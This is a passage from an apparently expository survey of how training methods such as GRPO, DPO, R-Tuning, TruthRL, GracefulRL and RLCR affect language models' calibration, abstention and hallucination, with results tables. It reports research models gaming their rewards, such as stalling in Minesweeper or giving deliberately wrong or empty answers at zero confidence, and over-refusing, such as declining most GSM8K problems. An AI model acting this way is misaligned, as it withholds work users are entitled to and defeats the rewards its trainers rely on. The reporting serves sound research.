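This matters when a system uses confidence to decide which questions to look up. Before further training, raising the threshold for a search from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions looked up only from 25% to 31%. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased it from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 70%, the system looked up 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain it would have got from looking up all of them.

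The results for the starting model also suggest that training had not destroyed the signal. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, nine-tenths of its answers had an average confidence that rounds to 100%, so a user would have seen the same figure for all of them. When these answers were ranked by the tiny differences in their confidence, the lowest group was right 65% of the time and the highest nearly 100%.

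Xie and colleagues recommend a short stage of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning as a repair. For mathematics and trivia, they trained the model on its own correct answers. Training on its own answers to the mathematics problems raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, while training on the original answers lowered it to 83.1%. Because the model had produced these answers itself, training on them also largely avoids Schulman's problem of teaching a model to state facts it doesn't know.

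Supervised fine-tuning in general may explain less of the repair than the theory suggests. The training data included examples of the model's answers labelled as right or wrong, and the researchers measured confidence on mathematics and trivia by asking the model for the same judgment. They also tested the model only on tasks it had been trained on. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, without those labels, might repair much less.

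### When the answer only repeats the reasoning

Models that reason before they answer raise a further problem. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions and to label messages as safe or unsafe. They used 500 training examples for each task and took the token probability of the final choice as the confidence. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model are below, with accuracy first and ECE second. The researchers trained on the first and third question sets and kept the other two for testing.

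| Test | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | Their remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CommonsenseQA | 81%, 0.168 | 81%, 0.060 | 84%, 0.148 | 82%, 0.106 |
| OpenBookQA | 92%, 0.072 | 92%, 0.043 | 94%, 0.049 | 96%, 0.018 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 82%, 0.173 | 88%, 0.039 | 89%, 0.107 | 88%, 0.071 |
| XSTest | 84%, 0.155 | 87%, 0.068 | 86%, 0.135 | 89%, 0.064 |

The model was already overconfident before reinforcement learning, and it remained so afterward. A model that is always 100% confident has an ECE equal to its error rate, and after reinforcement learning the two were close. On CommonsenseQA, for instance, the error rate was 16% and the ECE was 0.148. Most of the improvement in ECE therefore came from making fewer errors.

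Yaldiz and colleagues looked for the cause by sampling 64 answers to each training question from the untrained models. Between 95% and almost 100% of these answers gave the final choice a probability above 99%, whether or not it was right. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the samples, so it had almost no expressions of doubt to strengthen.

They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that it had written for a different question and that supported a different option. In at least 92% of cases the model switched to that option, and it again gave its choice a probability close to 100%. The final token just copies the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability measures how clearly the text points to an option and is only weak evidence that the option is right.

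This diagnosis complicates the comparison between the two training methods. The supervised models learned to answer without reasoning because the datasets contained none to imitate, so their better calibration may come as much from the absence of reasoning as from the training method. Yaldiz and colleagues also chose the best version of each model by its performance on the test questions, which may make all the trained models look somewhat better than they are.

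Their remedy applies ordinary reinforcement learning to the reasoning and a separate loss to the final choice. This loss pushes the probability of the choice towards 100% if it is right, and pushes the probabilities of all the options towards equality if it is wrong. The model kept most of its accuracy gains, and its ECE fell on all four tests.

This remedy reduces overconfidence, but its target would leave the model somewhat overconfident even if training worked perfectly. Suppose the model labels messages as safe or unsafe and is right 80% of the time on some kind of message. The loss pushes its confidence toward 100% when it is right and 50% when it is wrong, so if it can't tell these cases apart, its confidence will settle at 90%. A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score doesn't have this problem.

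Yaldiz and colleagues also tried simply adjusting the models' confidence scores after ordinary reinforcement learning. For the largest model, one such method reduced ECE from 0.107 to 0.041 on OpenAI Moderation and from 0.135 to 0.016 on XSTest. They don't report AUROC, though, and adjusting the scores can lower ECE even if it gives every answer the same confidence.

### What happens to "I don't know"

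Correctness-only rewards also affect abstention. Yaldiz and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same question. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below.

Suppose a model attempts a question eight times and is right once, wrong five times and abstains twice. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the average reward is 1/8. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the right answer scores +2.65 and the other seven attempts score −0.38 each. Training therefore discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the question has no effect on training. An abstention can never score above its group's average, so this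 training never directly encourages one, even on questions far beyond the model's ability.

A model that loses the habit of abstaining in this way can still have the signal it needs to abstain. In Gemma 2, pre-training produced features for unfamiliar names, and fine-tuning seems to have connected refusals to them. Reinforcement learning could weaken that connection without changing the features. Rewarding abstentions more than errors might then restore the behaviour with fairly little training.

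OpenAI's o4-mini almost never declined a SimpleQA question, as this arithmetic would predict. But gpt-5-thinking-mini, a newer model that also reasons before it answers, declined about half. So a model can be trained to reason and still abstain, though we can't tell from this comparison which rewards made the difference.

### Do reasoning models invent more?

Studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning models hallucinate more than ordinary models. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared six pairs of models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-R1, on three hallucination benchmarks and found that the reasoning models hallucinated more. An analysis of 200 cases from one benchmark traced most errors to wrong steps in the reasoning. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that the effect depends on how the model was trained. Models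 that had only reinforcement learning, or only supervised fine-tuning on another model's reasoning, hallucinated more than their ordinary counterparts, while models that had both tended to hallucinate less.

Part of the conflict comes from the choice of models. Four of the six pairs in the first study used small models that had learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning on the output of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The second study also found that models trained this way hallucinate more. Their errors fit Goldberg's warning about imitating a model with different knowledge, and they are weak evidence against reinforcement learning itself. The second study suggests another explanation, that imitation teaches models to produce long reasoning but not to use it to search for facts and correct mistakes.

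### What would reconcile the results

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from researchers measuring confidence in different ways. After a model has reasoned its way to an answer, the token probability of the answer mostly reflects the reasoning, as the swapping experiment showed. Agreement among samples measures whether separate attempts reach the same conclusion. A stated percentage could in principle take into account signs of trouble in the reasoning, such as an abandoned approach or conflicting calculations. The same round of reinforcement learning could therefore leave token probability useless and still improve stated confidence.

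The early evidence doesn't support that hope. Tian and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning did not improve the calibration of stated confidence, but they tested chatbots from 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length. Lee and Lee trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics using reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. On other kinds of questions, the model's stated confidence predicted whether its answers were correct slightly better than token probability did, but barely better than chance.

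A better test would measure all three kinds of confidence in one model, on the same questions, before and after reinforcement learning. It would need to report AUROC as well as ECE, since ECE can fall just because accuracy rises. It would also need to compare against a supervised model that reasons before answering, so that any difference came from the training method rather than from the reasoning.

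## Training a model to invent less and to say when it does not know

Ordinary preference training and reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness do not specifically penalize false statements, so researchers have changed both kinds of reward to do so. A model can respond by learning which of its statements are likely to be false, or it can simply say less. A fall in errors therefore means little unless we also know how many correct answers the model stopped giving.

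### Preferring the more accurate answer

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, trained models to write biographies and answer medical questions more accurately. Professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes for one short biography, so the researchers automated the judging:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt. The training set had ten biographies of each of 296 well-known people, and six answers to each of six questions about 150 medical conditions.
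2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into single claims, such as the year of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's birth.
3. A scorer rates the claims. In one version, a small model checks them against the relevant Wikipedia article, and the answer's score is the share that the article supports. In the other version, GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, a base model answers it 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of the most common answer.
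4. Every pair of answers to the same prompt becomes a preference for the one with the higher average score, and DPO trains the model on these preferences.

Ten biographies of each person make 45 pairs, so 296 people supply up to 13,320 comparisons without human labels. The table gives the average number of claims per answer for Llama 2 7B, on people and conditions not in the training set. Meta had put the chat version through ordinary preference training.

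| Llama 2 7B | Biographies, right | Biographies, wrong | Medical, right | Medical, wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat version | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Factuality training, Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Factuality training, model's confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Training with Wikipedia cut the share of false claims by 58% in biographies and 40% in medical answers, compared with the chat version. The trained model made more correct claims and fewer false ones than the supervised version it started from, so the improvement didn't come from saying less. Human checkers found that the share of correct claims in biographies by the older Llama 1 rose from 58% to 85%, so the model wasn't just exploiting the automatic scorer.

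The version that relied on the model's own confidence shortened the biographies. With Llama 1, it removed 9.2 false claims and 3.2 true ones per biography. Removing the same number of claims at random would have taken out about 5.8 false and 6.6 true ones, so the cuts were selective. On medical questions, the same method raised Llama 1's share of correct claims only from 63.0% to 64.2%. Like every method based on agreement, this version treats a repeated misconception as a fact.

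### When the model also has to be helpful

Terse answers are less of a problem in a model that only writes biographies than in a general assistant. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a general assistant, Llama 2 70B, more factual. The model first sorts instructions into those that call for facts, such as a brief history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For the factual ones, supervised fine-tuning uses the model's own answers instead of human answers, because the human answers may contain facts the model never learned. Preference training then combines the usual comparisons of helpfulness with comparisons of factuality. The last column below shows how often an automatic judge preferred each model's answers to those of the standard assistant on general instructions.

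| Llama 2 70B | Right claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography | Preferred to standard assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27% |
| With standard preference training | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50% |
| With preference training on factuality alone | 19.8 | 23.9 | 41% |
| FLAME | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51% |

Standard preference training made biographies about a fifth longer and added more than two false claims for every true one. Training on factuality alone reversed this, but the biographies had less detail and the judge rated them lower. FLAME removed 6.5 false claims per biography while keeping the detail and the judge's approval. The FLAME model seems to have learned when to be brief. For Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, it wrote a short biography, while the standard assistant wrote a detailed one full of errors. Both wrote at length, and mostly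 correctly, about the better-known actor Ji Sung.

The gain is modest, since more than half of the FLAME model's biographical claims were still false. The source of the preferred answers also matters. In a pilot study with Llama 2 7B, Lin and colleagues used biographies written with the help of a search system as the preferred answers and those the model wrote unaided as the rejected ones. The preferred biographies were more accurate, but training on these pairs raised the model's false claims from 23.7 to 34.9 per biography.

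### Labelling what a model does not know

Factuality training teaches a model to leave out doubtful claims, but not to tell the user when it doesn't know. The earliest attempts to teach models to do this used supervised fine-tuning, which needs a list of questions the model can't answer. Researchers built the list from questions the model had failed to answer correctly.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, asked a base model each training question once. They added "I am sure" to the training example if the model's answer matched the reference, and "I am unsure" if it didn't. Both kinds of example kept the reference answer, so the model still learned to write answers it didn't know, but to mark them as unsure. In a variant, they asked each question ten times and marked the half with the most varied answers as unsure. The variant never checked the model's answers against the references,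 but it ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the original method in 8 of 12 comparisons.

On three sets of unanswerable questions, such as questions about made-up concepts, LLaMA 13B refused to answer 96% to 98% of the time after this training. After ordinary fine-tuning it refused only 2% to 12% of the time, even though the prompt allowed it to. Every question in these sets deserved a refusal, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. On ordinary questions about unfamiliar subjects, the ranking of LLaMA 13B's answers improved, but the ranking of LLaMA 7B's answers got worse on one of the two tests.

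Asking once also makes the labels noisy, since a question the model gets right half the time could land in either group by chance. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) sampled ten answers to each of 8,000 trivia questions. Its simplest method counts a question as known if the share of right answers reaches a threshold, and trains the model to refuse the rest. Another method uses every sample as a training example but replaces each wrong answer with a refusal, so a question with nine right answers and one wrong one gives nine answers and one refusal. Because imitation teaches a model to match the frequencies in its training data, a model that learned this perfectly would refuse that question one time in ten. The threshold method would train it to answer every time.

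Yang and colleagues also proposed two measures that compare the model before and after training. Prudence is the share of questions the new model refuses, out of those that neither model answers correctly. Over-conservativeness is the share it refuses out of those the old model answered correctly. A model that refuses everything scores 100% on both. Their overall honesty score averages prudence with 100% minus over-conservativeness, so a model that always refuses and one that never refuses both get 50%.

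### How refusal training goes too far

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) report the most striking case of over-refusal in *TruthRL*, where they trained a version of R-Tuning to compare with their own method. They asked the model factual questions from the CRAG benchmark, 256 times each, and trained it to answer "I don't know" to those it got wrong every time. Before training, the model solved 83.0% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Afterwards, it refused 91.3% of them and solved 2.4%.

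Misplaced caution is only part of the explanation. Ordinary fine-tuning on the CRAG answers, with no refusals, cut accuracy on GSM8K to 16.3%, so learning to give answers without reasoning was probably enough to damage the model's mathematics. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model on its own reasoning, including reasoning that ended in "I don't know", it still solved 79.5% of the problems and refused only 0.9%.

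Labels made before training also go out of date, because training changes what a model can answer. Reinforcement learning avoids this because it scores the model's current attempts.

### Paying for "I don't know"

The exam rule of Kalai and colleagues can also serve as a training reward. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, c for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above c. Wei and colleagues gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Adding 1 to each reward and halving the result gives 1, ½ and 0, so c is ½ in their method.

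In the earlier GRPO example, the model made eight attempts, with one right answer, two abstentions and five errors. Under correctness-only rewards, the abstentions and errors all score −0.38. With the three-way reward, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the right answer scores +2.12, each abstention +0.71 and each error −0.71. Training therefore encourages abstaining on this question. If the model had been right five times and wrong once, each abstention would have scored −0.71, and training would have discouraged it.

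Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, using another language model to judge the answers. They then tested the models on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions. The table gives averages over the four sets for Llama 3.1 8B, first answering from memory and then with retrieved documents. Responses that were neither correct nor wrong were abstentions. The two-way reward gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.

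| Llama 3.1 8B | Memory: right | Wrong | Abstained | Documents: right | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 32% | 53% | 15% | 38% | 54% | 8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25% | 75% | 0% | 41% | 59% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 20% | 34% | 47% | 40% | 49% | 11% |
| Two-way reward | 37% | 63% | 0% | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 31% | 21% | 49% | 44% | 19% | 37% |

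On CRAG alone, with documents, errors fell from 43.5% to 19.4% while right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Training also made the model better at answering, so comparing it with the untrained model understates how many right answers were lost to abstaining. A model trained with the two-way reward is a fairer comparison. Answering from memory, the TruthRL model gave 5.7 fewer right answers and 42.8 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than that model did. This suggests that about 12% of the answers it withheld would have been right. With documents, the figure was about 21%. Both are well below the 50% needed for answering to score as well as abstaining on average.

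The weaker Qwen2.5 7B lost more right answers. Answering from memory, it gave almost a fifth fewer after TruthRL than before any training. The threshold also worked poorly on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts at once. Llama, answering from memory, got 8.2% of them right and 16.0% wrong, so it was right on only a third of the questions it attempted and would have scored better by always abstaining. On average, the larger Llama 3.3 70B lost no right answers, but its wrong answers also fell less, from 28.6% to 21.0%.

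The researchers varied the reward for abstaining on CRAG. The first column shows these rewards converted to a scale where a right answer earns 1 and an error earns 0.

| Value of abstaining, c | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising c from 0.25 to 0.5 removed 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 1.1 right ones. Raising it to 0.75 removed another 3.6 wrong answers and 6.1 right ones. In theory, 50% to 75% of the answers lost in the second step should have been right, and by these figures about 63% were. Wei and colleagues conclude that c = 0.5 is best, but their measure, right answers minus wrong ones, is equivalent to the reward used at c = 0.5. Under a score that gives 0.75 for abstaining, the most cautious model would score highest.

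This training can be fragile. In one test, when they replaced the judging model with a simple rule-based check, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. This was probably because the rules rejected correct answers worded differently from the reference answer, so the model was rarely rewarded for answering.

### Why a model can stop trying

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, by Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), explains how such a collapse can happen even when the grading is perfect. The cause is policy gradients, the family of methods that includes GRPO.

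Early in training, a model fails most hard problems, so abstaining earns more than trying on nearly all of them, and training makes abstention more likely. As abstention approaches 100%, attempts disappear from the samples, and the model stops getting evidence that trying could earn more. The researchers prove that the gradient shrinks at least in proportion to the combined probability of all outcomes other than abstention. Suppose a toy model with one adjustable number per outcome abstains 98% of the time, succeeds 1% of the time and errs 1% of the time, with rewards of c = 0.4 for abstaining, 1 for success and 0 for an error. Its average reward is 0.402, and the gradient that would raise the probability of success is 0.01 × (1 − 0.402), or about 0.006. If success were ten times rarer, the gradient would be about ten times smaller.

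In a maze test, a small network could either head for a goal or take an easy path to a safe square. Its initial success rate was around 20%. With a reward of 0.1 for the safe square, the network ignored it, and with 0.3 or more it always went there. Only a narrow range of rewards in between produced useful behaviour. Adding a bonus for varied actions, a common remedy, didn't help.

The replacement, GracefulRL, maximises for each problem

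(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error)).

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the model can't settle on a policy that never succeeds. In the toy example, the gradient towards success is now about 0.59, a hundred times larger than before. In the group of eight attempts with c = 0.5, the ordinary reward pushes the single right answer up three times as hard as each abstention, while the new objective, in its basic form, pushes it up 13 times as hard.

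The two objectives have different optima, however. Suppose a model is right with probability q whenever it tries a certain problem. If q is below c, the ordinary reward is highest when the model never tries, whereas the new objective is highest when the model tries a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − q) of the time, which is 22% for q = 10% and c = 0.8. If q is above c, both objectives are highest when the model always answers. The attempts that GracefulRL preserves below the threshold let the model keep learning, but they also produce errors that a strict threshold would avoid.

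The protection also depends on sampling an occasional success. If every sampled attempt at a problem fails, only the second term of the objective has any effect, and that term favours abstaining. In the maze with c = 0.8, GracefulRL itself collapsed when it sampled 16 or 32 attempts at a time, but it still succeeded sometimes when it sampled 64.

### Fewer errors on competition mathematics

Arora and colleagues then trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Each model learned five levels of caution, from always attempting an answer (c = 0) to avoiding guesses (c = 0.8), and a sentence at the end of each prompt told it which level to use. On AIME, a hard competition for school students, the 4-billion-parameter model gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time at the lowest level and 8.9% at the highest. Its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points,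 so about 3 of the roughly 73 extra answers it withheld per 100 problems would have been right.

These figures also show that the model was still too willing to answer. At the lowest level 79.1% of answers were wrong, so at most 20.9% were right, and at the highest level at most 17.8% were. The model was right on no more than two-thirds of the problems it answered there, although c = 0.8 calls for a chance above 80%. A grader that gave 0.8 for abstaining would give it at most 0.76 per problem, less than the 0.8 it would give a model that always abstained. This is expected from an objective that keeps the model attempting problems below the threshold. Still, a model that solves a sixth of such problems is far more useful to a user than one that solves none.

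With c = 0.4, the ordinary reward did lead the 1.7-billion-parameter model to abstain on every training problem by the end, while GracefulRL reached 21% success and 58% abstention. The researchers also tried tying the reward for abstaining to the model's current success rate. This failed because the larger model, which abstained about 30% of the time at first, almost stopped abstaining after about 850 steps.

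TruthRL used GRPO with c = 0.5 and didn't collapse under a good judge, so the ordinary method can cause collapse but doesn't always. Its models started with far higher success rates than a base model has on competition mathematics. Its training objective also included a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which would resist any drift towards a single response. Arora and colleagues switched this penalty off in their mathematics experiments.

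The model sometimes abstained after finding signs of an error in its reasoning. In a problem about drawing marbles from an urn, it derived that the product of two whole numbers was 5/3. It tried again, got the same result, noted that it had probably made a mistake and answered "I don't know". In other cases it seemed to give up, citing the time a calculation would take.

The model's caution carried over to questions outside mathematics, though less clearly. On AbstentionBench, which contains 20 sets of answerable and unanswerable questions, the 4-billion-parameter model had an average F1 score of 0.677 at its most cautious, against 0.590 for a standard chat model of the same size. F1 combines the share of abstentions that were correct with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. About 45% of the questions were unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would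 score roughly 0.62, only slightly below the cautious model.

### Knowing when to stop in Minesweeper

The simplest fallback is to abstain from a single answer, but in Minesweeper a model has to decide at every turn whether to take another risk. Arora and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model on 36-cell boards with six mines. Clearing every safe cell counted as success, and hitting a mine or making an invalid move counted as an error. If the model survived to the turn limit without finishing, it earned c. The limit was eight turns in training and 12 in testing, which used 500 new boards.

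| Training | Success | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reward for surviving (c = 0) | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% |
| Ordinary policy gradient, c = 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

Caution did not reduce success at c = 0.5, where the model solved more boards and made about a third as many errors. Without a reward for surviving, errors became much more common towards the end of the game, when the model could earn a reward only by gambling. The researchers suggest that learning to play safely led the model to positions from which it could still win. That is plausible, but each row of the table is a single training run, and success doesn't rise steadily with c. The model trained with the ordinary method learned to stall until its turns ran out, which is easy in this game because choosing a cell that is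 already open uses up a turn at no risk.

### Learning to abstain or applying a threshold

A developer could also train a model to state its confidence accurately, then withhold every answer whose stated confidence falls below a chosen threshold. Arora and colleagues compared their method, GracefulRL, with this approach on mathematics. For the alternative, they used RLCR, which rewards both correctness and accurate stated confidence. They varied the confidence threshold for RLCR and the level of caution for GracefulRL. At both model sizes, GracefulRL solved more problems at the same error rate.

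The comparison doesn't settle which approach is better in principle. The smaller RLCR model used only three confidence values, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, so the threshold could divide its answers in only a few ways. The researchers tested the larger one at step 800, but its accuracy on AIME had peaked at about step 400 and then fallen somewhat while its confidence kept improving. RLCR also used an ordinary policy gradient, so some of GracefulRL's lead may come from its objective rather than from learning to abstain directly. Arora and colleagues suggest that training confidence with a similar objective might preserve more accuracy.

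Stated confidence lets a user choose any threshold after training and see which of the answers that pass it are least certain, an advantage that this test doesn't measure. A model that has learned only to abstain doesn't show which of its answers are more doubtful. But a single confidence score has no obvious use in a game like Minesweeper, where the model must learn what to do when it is unsure as well as how unsure it is.

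## Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can train a model to state its confidence as a percentage, but they can't observe the true chance that a particular answer is right. Supervised methods estimate that chance, then train the model to state the estimate. Reinforcement learning can skip the estimation step by scoring the model's stated confidence against whether the answer was right.

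### Imitating an estimate

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) reports that Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in an answer, using its measured accuracy as the target. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025) describes other methods that take their targets from agreement among samples, token probabilities or probes. Kapoor et al. (2024) trained an uncertainty estimate separately from the text the model writes, so this method doesn't teach the model to state its confidence in its replies.

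Bani-Harouni and colleagues object that a model trained by imitation can only be as well calibrated as its targets. Suppose a model answers a question ten times and gets it right seven times. A target based on that share labels all ten answers 70%, including the three wrong ones, so the model gets no practice telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

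Damani and colleagues use reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, answers it, writes an analysis of what might be wrong, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (q − y)².

This is the usual reward for correctness minus the Brier score. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

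p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero when q = p, so the model gets the highest average reward, p², by stating the true chance. Because p² rises with p, the model also gets a higher average reward by choosing an answer that is more likely to be right. The Brier score alone doesn't guarantee this. The table shows the average rewards when the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right.

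| What the model does | Brier score alone | RLCR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives its best answer at 60% confidence | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Gives its best answer at 100% confidence | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gives a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence | 0 | 0 |

A model trained on the Brier score alone does best by answering "banana" to every question and stating a 0% chance that the answer is correct, which would make it perfectly calibrated.

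RLCR's reward is closely related to the exam rule of Kalai and colleagues. One version of that rule gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. Its average score over thresholds t spread evenly from 0 to 1 is half of RLCR's reward plus a constant, so both have the same optimum.

RLCR never rewards a model for doing worse, but it gives little reward for progress on the hardest questions. Raising the chance of success from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 to the average reward, but raising it from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03. Under correctness-only rewards, both improvements add 0.10.

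### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs mixed in with irrelevant ones. They removed both needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They tested it on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. For comparison, they trained a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right.

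| Qwen2.5 7B | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Six other sets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

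The correctness-only model stated a confidence above 90% for nearly every answer on HotpotQA. RLCR almost eliminated calibration error there with no clear loss of accuracy. It also raised AUROC from chance to 0.69, which means the model's stated confidence became better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

An average error of 0.21 on the other sets is still large. RLCR's ECE was 0.34 on SimpleQA, where the model got 12% of the questions right, and 0.30 on CommonsenseQA, where it got 91% right. A model that is right 91% of the time can be overconfident by at most 9 points on average, so most of the error on CommonsenseQA must have been underconfidence.

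RLCR's advantage over a classifier was smaller in mathematics. After training on 15,000 problems, both had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics tests, but the classifier had the higher AUROC, 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR caught up when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 solutions with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. But this version was less accurate on other subjects, at 43.8% against 50.9% for plain RLCR. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a line to the prompt warning against this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

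Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its replies were less than half as long. Asking the correctness-only model to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

RLCR training can lower a model's confidence in a wrong answer without stopping it from making one up, as an example from SimpleQA shows. The question asks who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, and the correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The model trained only for correctness answered Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The RLCR model answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence and noted that this was not a well-known figure in oceanography. A confidence of 25% is still too high for a made-up name, but it would at least have warned a user.

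A single percentage also doesn't describe the alternatives to the chosen answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR to several answers in one reply, each with its own confidence. For a patient with fever who was coughing up blood, the model gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. Writing three diagnoses together took 510 tokens on average, compared with 1,378 for three separate replies from an ordinary RLCR model. But the diagnosis listed first was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary model's answers.

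### Keeping the answer fixed

Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid the problem of deliberate errors in another way. Their model first writes an answer, which training treats as fixed, and then states a whole number from 0 to 10. The reward applies only to that number, so giving a worse answer can't increase it. It is logarithmic:

ln q for a right answer, and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one.

This is also a proper scoring rule, but it penalizes false certainty far more than the Brier score does. A wrong answer at 50% confidence scores −0.7, and one at 90% scores −2.3. At 100% the score would be minus infinity, so the researchers limit q to between 0.001 and 0.999, making the worst score −6.9. With these limits, a model should choose 10 over 9 only if its chance of being right is above about 97.8%, compared with 95% under the Brier score.

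They trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA and compared its stated confidence with other measures.

| Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence before training | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.113 | 0.821 |
| Probe trained on activations | 0.019 | 0.817 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.023 | 0.859 |

Accuracy stayed at 63.1%. The rise in AUROC matters most, because rescaling could not have produced it. The stated numbers barely separated right answers from wrong ones before training, but afterwards they did so better than agreement among ten answers, with a fraction of the compute. The model therefore had useful information about its errors that its stated confidence hadn't reflected.

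The same training reduced ECE from 0.532 to 0.082 on questions with several right answers. On two tests not used in training, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 for medical exam questions but stayed at about 0.29 for CommonsenseQA, although AUROC rose on both. All the models in the study had between 3 and 9 billion parameters.

Keeping the answer fixed may work less well after a model has learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Damani and colleagues took a model they had rewarded only for correctness and trained just its analysis and confidence, using the Brier score. ECE on HotpotQA fell to 0.08, but AUROC reached only 0.53. They suggest that the earlier training may have made the model's outputs too uniform, and that learning to answer and learning to judge answers may help each other. When they applied the Brier score to the whole reply instead, accuracy fell to zero, and the model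 gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

### When a wrong answer pays

A reward for correctness doesn't always prevent this collapse. If RLCR used the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, a model with a 60% chance of being right would earn an average of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 by giving its best answer with 60% confidence, which is less than the 0 it would earn by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

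Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next one, but it could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. When trained with the logarithmic reward, it gave invalid answers almost every time. With RLCR's reward, it predicted the next draw correctly 34% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. But on HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic reward didn't fall into this pattern, and its accuracy was only 2.6 points below RLCR's.

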